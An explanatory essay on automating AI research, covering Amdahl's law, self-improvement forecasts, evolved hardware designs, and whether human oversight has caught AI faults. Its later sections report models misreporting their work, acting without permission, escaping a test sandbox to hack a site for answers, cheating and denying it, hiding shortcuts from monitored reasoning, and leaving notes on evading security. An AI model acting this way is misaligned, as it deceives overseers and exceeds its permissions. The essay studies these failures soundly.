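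The test is better for comparing models with each other, because they all faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably a real improvement, though with 129 moments either figure could easily be off by eight points. The test measures how well a model chooses the next step of an investigation that a person had already decided to start. Choosing what to investigate is a different skill, and an Anthropic employee quoted in the same article thought people were still better at "seeing the bigger picture".

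### Amdahl's law

Even a small human share can limit how fast AI research goes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that people must still do at their old speed, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. For example, people might still have to do 10 days of a project that used to take 100 (h = 0.1), while AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster (s = 10), in 9 days. The project then takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

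| Share people must do | AI ten times faster | AI a hundred times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

People's work also comes to take up most of the schedule. In the example, people's 10 days were a tenth of the original project but are more than half of the new one. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks AI is worst at to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic has already run into this with code review, because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Its staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

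The formula assumes that the human part stays the same size and that the steps happen one after another. Eight times as much code could make the human part bigger, but people can also plan one project while agents work on another. The part that AI doesn't speed up also includes waiting for chips to finish experiments, unless AI finds a way to run fewer of them, so removing people would not remove every limit.

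The law also shows why companies will be tempted to cut the human share of the work, since the same cut speeds up a project more as AI gets faster. If AI is ten times faster than people, cutting the human share from 10% to 5% speeds up the whole project by about 31%. If AI is a hundred times faster, the same cut speeds it up by about 83%.

### Is the remaining human share permanent?

People at AI companies keep some decisions because AI makes them badly, and others because the company doesn't want AI to make them. Choosing a promising experiment is mostly the first kind, and approving a release is mostly the second. Only the first kind supports the claim that AI lacks the ability to work without human direction, since a company can hand the second kind over to AI whenever it likes.

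Anthropic accepts that the ability to choose the right problems may matter most, and that today's training methods might never produce it. In that case, progress might depend on a new idea as important as the transformer. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that people have for years used models to help build the next ones, and that efforts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

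Taste is also hard to train in practice, which is a reason to expect slow progress. Agents have done best where a computer can score each attempt quickly, but a researcher may learn only after years whether a problem was worth choosing, and each field has few such outcomes to learn from. Still, people also learn taste from few examples.

One of Anthropic's three replies is that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The many small gains in the public speed contest support this, but the transformer's outsized share of the efficiency gains counts against it. If a few rare ideas produce most of the progress, an AI that does only the routine work leaves the most valuable part to people.

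Another reply is that AI without any taste of its own would still speed up research, since each person could direct much more work. That's true, but people would still be needed to direct it. Anthropic's boldest reply is that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The company's next-step test is early evidence for this, but it has the problems described above.

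Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to big leaps, citing the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude does. That growth is impressive, but it measures how much of the work Claude does under supervision, not how original the work is. The record Thickstun cites, on the other hand, may understate what AI can do now, because it comes largely from weaker models. Nobody has given a good reason why the human share must be permanent. There is strong evidence that AI is taking over the work of carrying out research, but still little evidence that it is taking over the choice of what to research.

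### Forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He meant a system that someone could tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that would then do the whole job alone.

OpenAI's goal is less ambitious than what Clark forecasts. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, though it defined and measured that goal itself. It says the 2028 system will work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach its goal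 even if Clark's forecast proves wrong.

Critics doubt both the forecasts and the motives behind them. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but doesn't amount to "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Axios called Anthropic's announcement partly a "positioning play". Giansiracusa is right that the code figures alone don't show a great leap. METR's estimate is harder to dismiss as marketing, since it measures model performance and METR took no payment for it. But even a doubled pace falls far short of an AI that builds its successor alone.

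Loose definitions make the argument worse. According to Fortune, some companies count any AI contribution to a better model as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. That claim is easy to defend under the first definition but much harder under the second.

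For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work machines would take over. They expected machines to take over engineering before generating ideas, and thought near-term automation would focus on coding. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests of the time. Models have since reached the top of several such tests, and both the order of automation and the speed-up broadly match their expectations. The interviews provided no comparable evidence about when, or whether, machines would take over generating ideas.

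*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off as automation increases. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new figures can fit several of their views. Someone who thinks rare insights drive progress can accept that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and still expect a plateau. To change that person's mind, an AI would have to choose a research direction that experts had overlooked or rejected and that led to a better model.

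## What systems produced without human design look like

Automated searches have found designs that experts had overlooked or thought impossible, though in electronics, robotics and small programs rather than in choosing which AI research to do. These designs are much smaller than a language model, so engineers can take them apart and see what a working system looks like when no human designed its details.

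### Thompson's tone circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the most famous system produced without human design. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He left the design to an evolutionary search, running on a chip that software can rewire.

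Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of all 100 cells, which allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁵⁴².

An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock or filter them with components outside the chip. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses one cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one wave of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

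The search worked as follows:

1. It started with 50 random strings of bits.
2. A computer loaded each string into the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order.
3. An instrument added up the output voltage during each burst, and the computer turned the totals into a score.
4. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-scoring strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

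The score was

score = (1/10) · | k₁ · (total output during the low tones) − k₂ · (total output during the high tones) |

so a circuit did well if its output differed as much as possible between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, but the small difference mattered. With equal constants, a useless circuit that copied its input to its output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck there. In an earlier attempt, Thompson had counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold. That failed too, because it gave no credit for small steps in the right direction.

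The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input. There was clear progress by generation 650, though at generation 2,550 the output still had waveforms that Thompson says a digital designer would find "utterly absurd". The last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and he stopped at 5,000. Each test took about five seconds, so the testing alone needed

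50 circuits × 5 seconds × 5,000 generations = 1,250,000 seconds ≈ 14.5 days

Thompson spent the time on another project.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed. The working core had only 32 cells. But the circuit got worse when he fixed certain cells that had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them did severe damage, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

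Later analysis showed that the disconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and slightly changed those signals' delays. The main mechanism was harder to explain. The circuit went completely quiet during the high half of each wave, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half, it responded correctly to how long the half had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The analysts guessed that a slow build-up or leakage of charge somewhere in the chip kept the time, but they couldn't confirm it. Even without fully understanding the circuit, they could show that every wave reset it to a stable state, so it was very unlikely to fail suddenly after long service.

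In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that it had been exposed to during the search. At 43 °C, beside a light bulb, and at 23.5 °C, with the windows open on a cool evening, its output flickered for a small part of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who run such searches, describes greater sensitivity, reporting that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory.

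Thompson's evolved circuit also lost some performance on another chip of the same model. When he moved it to a different corner of the original chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit had depended on conditions that stayed constant throughout the search. To prevent this, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

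People chose the chip, which corner of it to use, the positions of the input and output, the task, the score and the rules of the search, but nothing about how the circuit would work.

### A space antenna and radio chips

NASA used a similar method to design working equipment. Its engineers needed small antennas for the three Space Technology 5 satellites, which launched on 22 March 2006. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they used two evolutionary algorithms, which represented and scored antennas differently, and built the best design from each. When the mission's requirements changed during testing, the engineers made small changes to the algorithms and evolved new antennas instead of designing them by hand. The antenna that flew looks like a bent paper clip.

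The antenna's odd shape caused little concern because engineers could test whether the finished antenna met every requirement before launch. They had specified the frequencies, the space available and the directions in which it had to work, and had also decided that it would consist of bent wire.

Researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras have applied automated search to chips for wireless communication. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that engineers usually adjust a few regular templates, which rules out most possible designs. Their method instead works backwards from the desired behaviour to a shape.

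*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how researchers divided a patch of chip into a grid of pixels, each either raised or lowered, and trained neural networks to predict the electromagnetic behaviour of any pattern. A search then generated 4,000 random patterns, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, altered them at random and repeated the process. The largest grid, 25 by 25, allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸. One design took about six minutes, compared with an estimated 21 days by traditional methods.

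The AI-designed chip layouts resemble random blotches. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) also describes counterintuitive layouts that outperform conventional ones.

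Sengupta's remark needs a qualification, because the physics of these chips is well understood. The networks predicted how the patterns would behave, and the manufactured chips performed much as predicted. Engineers lack a short explanation of why one pattern works and a slightly different one doesn't. They can test a design without that explanation, but they need it to repair or adapt one. People also chose the target behaviour, the grid and the simulations that trained the networks. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* adds that people still have to correct faulty designs.

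### Loopholes and accidents

Most of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected come from simulations. In each simulation, researchers supplied the world, the building blocks and usually a score, and left the rest to evolution. The most common surprise was a system that scored highly by doing something the researchers didn't want.

In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid towers that fell over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

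A program for repairing faulty software scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. Years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, a far more capable program, did much the same thing when it removed the markers that its researchers used to detect false claims.

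Charles Ofria, another computer scientist, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them passed by chance. He solved the problem only by tracking replication rates in the normal environment. The organisms were short programs with no awareness of the test, and they evolved ways to pass it simply because it removed some variants and spared others.

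Thompson's circuit and the deleted files both came from searches that selected changes only by whether they raised the score. Such a search doesn't distinguish resources that people meant to provide from ones they left there by accident. The electromagnetic coupling between cells and the deletable answer file were both accidents, and only a person who knew the purpose could tell that the first was welcome and the second was not.

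### Parts with several jobs

Automatic designs are also hard to understand. Thompson's explanation is that human designers have to keep a system simple enough to think about, so they divide it into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at larger scales. Without those limits, a designer would have to consider the detailed physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. A search that tests the whole device doesn't need to divide it this way, so it can use one part for several purposes at the same time.

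Lehman and colleagues give two examples. In a test of the EC-Star system, a solution gave the right answer in every possible case, even though it had too few rules to do the job by themselves. It also relied on the order in which the computer evaluated them. In another experiment, simulated organisms kept producing a substance that benefited their neighbours but put them at a disadvantage, long after the researchers expected selection to eliminate the behaviour. The genes responsible overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. A developer who tried to delete an unwanted behaviour from such a system could easily break a function the system needs.

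Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, because a random change to a padded program is less likely to hit something important. Padded programs therefore leave more working offspring, even though the padding slows the search.

A search is also more likely to find a common kind of solution than a neat but rare one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple wheeled robots that had to reach a light. A well-known human design steers smoothly towards the light, but many of the evolved robots reached it by spinning. Very few settings produce smooth steering, because it needs a delicate balance between the two wheels, while a huge range of settings produces useful spinning. Spinning also worked better at high speed and in the corners of the arena.

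### When the results look familiar

These stories overstate how strange automatic designs usually are. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody sent in the runs that worked as expected, so the collection can't show how often surprises happen. Ordinary papers have the opposite bias, because researchers tend to fix a loophole, rerun the experiment and report only the final version.

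Some results in the collection are surprising because they are so familiar. When a problem has only a few good solutions, different processes are likely to find the same ones. One search for tables rewarded a flat top, stability and low weight, and its results included the classic four-legged design. Simulated soft creatures evolved opposing muscles and stiff, bone-like supports. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, parasites appeared that used their neighbours' code to reproduce, followed by programs immune to them. Searches for learning rules have also rediscovered textbook methods, such as temporal-difference learning.

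An AI-designed system can also look strange but work partly in familiar ways. In 2026, engineers measured the electric fields in a pixelated radio filter that AI had designed. Its layout was hard to read, but the fields resembled those of coupled transmission lines and stubs, which are standard components of human-designed filters.

Whether a system splits into readable modules depends partly on what the search rewards. Researchers measure modularity by dividing a network into groups and comparing the connections inside them with the number expected by chance. In its simplest form, with L connections in total, the measure is

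Q = Σ [ (connections inside the group) / L − (connection ends in the group / 2L)² ]

summed over the groups. Suppose a network has two groups with five connections inside each and one between them. Then L is 11, each group has 11 connection ends, and Q = 2 × (5/11 − 1/4) ≈ 0.41. If each group has only three internal connections and five run between them, Q falls to about 0.05.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits for one fixed goal and got tangled designs. When they instead alternated between two goals that shared the same sub-problems, the circuits became modular. For both goals, a circuit had to check whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and do the same for a second pair. One goal required both pairs to pass the check, and the other required at least one to pass. The modular circuits had a separate part for each check, so a few changes to the connections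 were enough to switch goals.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another cause of modularity in 2013. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of a small artificial retina. Selecting for accuracy alone produced tangled networks. When they also added a small penalty for connections, the networks became far more modular and adapted faster to new tasks.

Thompson's circuit faced neither pressure. Its task never changed, extra wires carried no penalty, and he notes that nothing in his encoding favoured modules. Unreadable structure therefore results from particular conditions, not from a law of automated design, and developers could easily change some of those conditions. A modular system is easier to study, but someone still has to work out what each module does.

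### Three routes to advanced AI

Advanced AI could come about with little human design in at least three ways. The most radical is what Clune called "AI-generating algorithms" in 2019. One automated process would search for architectures, another would search for learning rules, and a third would create the environments in which the systems learn. Intelligence would develop from simple beginnings, as it did in nature. In the second way, people build a capable system, which designs a successor, and so on for many generations. In the third, developers train a system on human data and use few hand-designed parts, which is close to how they make language models now.

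No advanced AI has come from either of the first two routes, so everything in their columns below is inference from small experiments and general arguments. The third column draws partly on existing models.

| | Evolved from simple beginnings | Many AI-designed generations later | Trained on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Probably lowest, with no shared language to start from | Uncertain, depending on whether each generation has to be readable | Opaque weights, but the system can use human language |
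| Goals | Whatever helped its ancestors to survive selection | The first system's goals, altered by successive redesigns | Shaped by human text, examples and rewards, not always as intended |
| Resemblance to people | Mainly where both faced similar problems | Strong at first, then possibly fading | Strong in concepts and style, uncertain in motives |
| Remaining human input | The search, the basic rules of the environments and the computers | The first system, the original goal and any approvals that people keep | The data, the rewards and most of the development process |

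Evolving AI systems in competition with one another removes one of the main reassurances about AI, Pinker and LeCun's argument that machines won't want to dominate because they never went through natural selection. A crude version of the problem has already appeared in small robots that researchers equipped with blue lights and rewarded for finding food and avoiding poison. In some runs, once robots had begun to treat blue light as a sign of food, competitors evolved that lit up beside the poison. Others hid their lights by driving behind the food. The robots had no motives in any human sense and had never seen a human lie, but competition and a signal were enough to produce deceptive behaviour. Cooperative conditions produced honest signals, so the choice of environment could be the most important human input left.

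A pure version of this route may never be practical, given how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. Developers can instead start from language models, as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, did. In 2026 he also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI that poses and solves its own research questions. It raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Clune told the magazine that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. If his company or another succeeds by starting from language models, the result will belong to the second route, and the language model it started from will have learned from people.

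How much of that inheritance would last is hard to say. Suppose each redesign has a 2% chance of losing some valued trait, such as a habit of explaining itself honestly, and nothing restores it. The chance that the trait survives n redesigns is

0.98ⁿ

which falls to about one half after 35. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out two important forces. Developers or the AI systems themselves might check for the trait and repair it, in which case it could last indefinitely. Or the trait might lower the score, in which case selection would remove it much faster.

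Selection can also favour traits that serve nobody's purpose. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, they expected better results, but the organisms evolved to stop mutating. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short run but prevented later improvement. A self-redesigning AI might similarly settle on changes that protect its current form, though this is speculative because, unlike blind selection, it could plan ahead. Schlak relays a Reuters report that an AI system inside OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around security measures. If the report is accurate, one generation can also try to influence the next through ordinary writing that its developers didn't intend to pass on.

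Systems produced by the second route may or may not be readable. Agents that work on a large program have to edit one another's code while requirements keep changing, so they may find organised code useful even if no person reads it. The changing requirements resemble the alternating goals that produced modular circuits in Kashtan and Alon's work. Agents don't edit a neural network's weights in this way, so this reason for organisation doesn't apply to them. Genewein and colleagues treat a shift to a new kind of AI and recursive improvement as separate pathways that could occur together. If a new architecture no longer needed human language for its reasoning, people would lose a source of evidence they have with current models.

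Today the second route relies heavily on people. Zitong Yang, whose automated search had matched the best Stanford students on one task, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He thinks the main obstacle is that AI can't yet judge its own results well enough.

The third route keeps the closest connection to people, though they design few of the details. A model trained on human writing can discuss its plans in words that people understand. But R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese suggests that this depends on what developers reward. How human a later system remained would probably depend less on the number of generations than on whether each one still learned from human writing and was still rewarded for being understood.

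## Whether human involvement has worked as a check

People still choose the data, rewards and tests for language models, so if human design work keeps AI safe, it should be doing so now. In 2026, developers caught some faults before release but learned of others only after a system had acted on the real internet.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it did worse in two respects on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks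 without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements.

This is strong evidence that people can act as a check. As Pinker's account of engineering predicts, OpenAI's researchers found the faults before any customer did, and the company gave up a release it had good commercial reasons to make.

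The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence that human design keeps a system safe. Presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to make a less honest model, but training produced one, and people found out by testing it. The release decision worked as a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and such a gate would work equally well on a model designed entirely by machines, provided the tests were good enough.

A check at release also doesn't cover a model that is already running inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said development has to be safe there too. For GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it.

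OpenAI tightened these controls after agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests in July broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced a pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

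### What the cheating rates show

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

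| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers' choices have a large effect, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. If training led to cheating regardless of those choices, the rates should be much closer together. It's also encouraging that the lowest rate belongs to the model OpenAI released seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

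But the comparison can't show which choices matter, because the models differ in size, age, data and amount of reinforcement learning. Google made both the third and last models in the table, so the developer alone explains little. Finding the cause would require training the same base model twice, with a single difference. A low rate might also reflect training on similar tests, although Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* guards against this by keeping the test items private.

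The simplest thing a person can do about cheating is to forbid it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The honest success rate was therefore

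41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still produced passes by cheating, and four models cheated more under some of the added instructions than without them.

Kouremetis also found far more cheating than earlier auditors. The US standards agency NIST had found it in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The audits covered different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that how much cheating auditors catch depends heavily on how closely they look.

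Asking a model what it did cannot replace checking its work. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Research Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A faulty score could therefore cause a safety problem in the finished model as well as a nuisance for the engineers.

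### A correction that hid the fault

Google came close to running the controlled comparison by accident. Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that was supposed to discourage shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also reached the written reasoning. In outline, the engineers wanted

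reward = task score − penalty for taking a shortcut

but part of what they had was

reward = task score − penalty for writing about a shortcut

A model can raise the second reward by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have made the correction look successful. People trained against a fault, and much of it came back in a less visible form, which clearly favours Yudkowsky and Soares's side over Pinker's. People had also caused the problem, because the skilled engineers running the process let a misplaced penalty through. More human involvement would have helped only if someone had checked that part of the process.

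To Google's credit, it noticed and published the result, and gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic reported a different kind of failure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During testing and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

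Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. But the order of events counts against the claim that human involvement worked as a check, because Claude acted outside the company before people worked out what had happened. Testing is meant to be the stage at which faults do no harm, but these tests were reaching the public internet.

Outside testers saw similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts aren't rates, since they depend on how many tests each model took.

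Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This kind of containment works even if nobody understands why the model misbehaved, but a useful product will eventually need that access back.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these faults showed up in behaviour that somebody could, in principle, have watched. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports one that people can't see even with the training data in front of them.

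Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Take a language model and give it a trait, such as a fondness for owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write thousands of sequences of numbers, and throw out anything that isn't just numbers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those sequences.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Sequences from a teacher without the trait had no such effect. The same thing happened with a teacher that had become broadly malicious from training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

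The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so the numbers can't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. The paper's mathematical argument explains why a shared starting point matters. Let w₀ be the weights that both models begin with, and suppose the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J describe how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and a training step that pulls the student towards those outputs moves its weights in the direction

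JᵀJd

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher or away from it, multiply it by d:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about, and it generally moves towards it. The proof covers one small step, and real training takes many, so it makes the result understandable but doesn't guarantee it in every case.

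Reading and filtering data is one of the main ways people direct training, but it may not work as a check when a model writes the data for another copy of itself. A careful reader has some chance of noticing what is wrong with text that people wrote, but may find nothing wrong with the model's text because it contains nothing objectionable. Some training, such as Absolute Zero's, already relies on data of this kind.

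Using a teacher from a different base model is a fairly easy precaution. A successor that starts from new random weights should also be much less exposed than a copy that receives further training. But developers would need to track which model wrote each piece of data, and an automated process that swaps data freely between versions could easily lose that record. Anthropic worries more generally that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent while people understand it less.

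### Reading the finished network

If people can't rely on having designed a system or read its data, they might still inspect what training produced. NASA flew its evolved antenna after testing it against the mission's requirements. No complete list of requirements exists for a language model, so tests alone aren't enough, and being able to read the weights would help a lot.

Two results from late 2026 suggest that this is less hopeless than people thought. A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs, turns the total into an activation, and passes that on. The standard view was that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, perhaps responding to both cats and contracts, because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained extra networks to separate the concepts, but these networks introduce their own errors.

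Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it's negative without counting as muddled. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reached the compatible conclusion that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

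These findings weaken the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people understand only how the system grew. They also fit the evidence from evolved circuits that automatically produced designs are not always tangled.

But these results do not show that people can now read a model. Knowing each neuron's job does not show how the neurons work together, which is usually where the danger lies. If 90% of neurons have one main job and a behaviour depends on 20 picked at random, the chance that all 20 have one main job is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance would be higher if the important neurons are clearer than average, which they may well be. The results would support the claim that human involvement works as a check much more directly if somebody used them to predict a fault before it appeared in any test.

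### Handing the checking to AI

There are also too many neurons, logs and lines of code for people to read, so companies increasingly have AI do the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. This would have been an improvement, since human engineers had let all of them through, but about two thirds would still have reached users.

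AI can help to fix faults as well as find them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated the search for better safety training. In each round, several attack methods try to get harmful answers out of a model. The system then tries different ways of training on the successful attacks, first in small pilots and then at full scale. It scores each candidate by

safety gain = attack success rate before − attack success rate after

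A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. Across four models, the success rate of one demanding attack not used in training fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The attack succeeded 56.69% of the time against the best of the leading commercial models in the comparison.

So automated safety work can beat what leading companies have achieved, at least on this measure. People still chose the attacks, the training methods and the definition of an unsafe answer, and the search procedure stayed fixed from round to round. Nearly a third of the attacks still worked. More importantly, refusing harmful requests is a part of safety that a program can measure fairly well.

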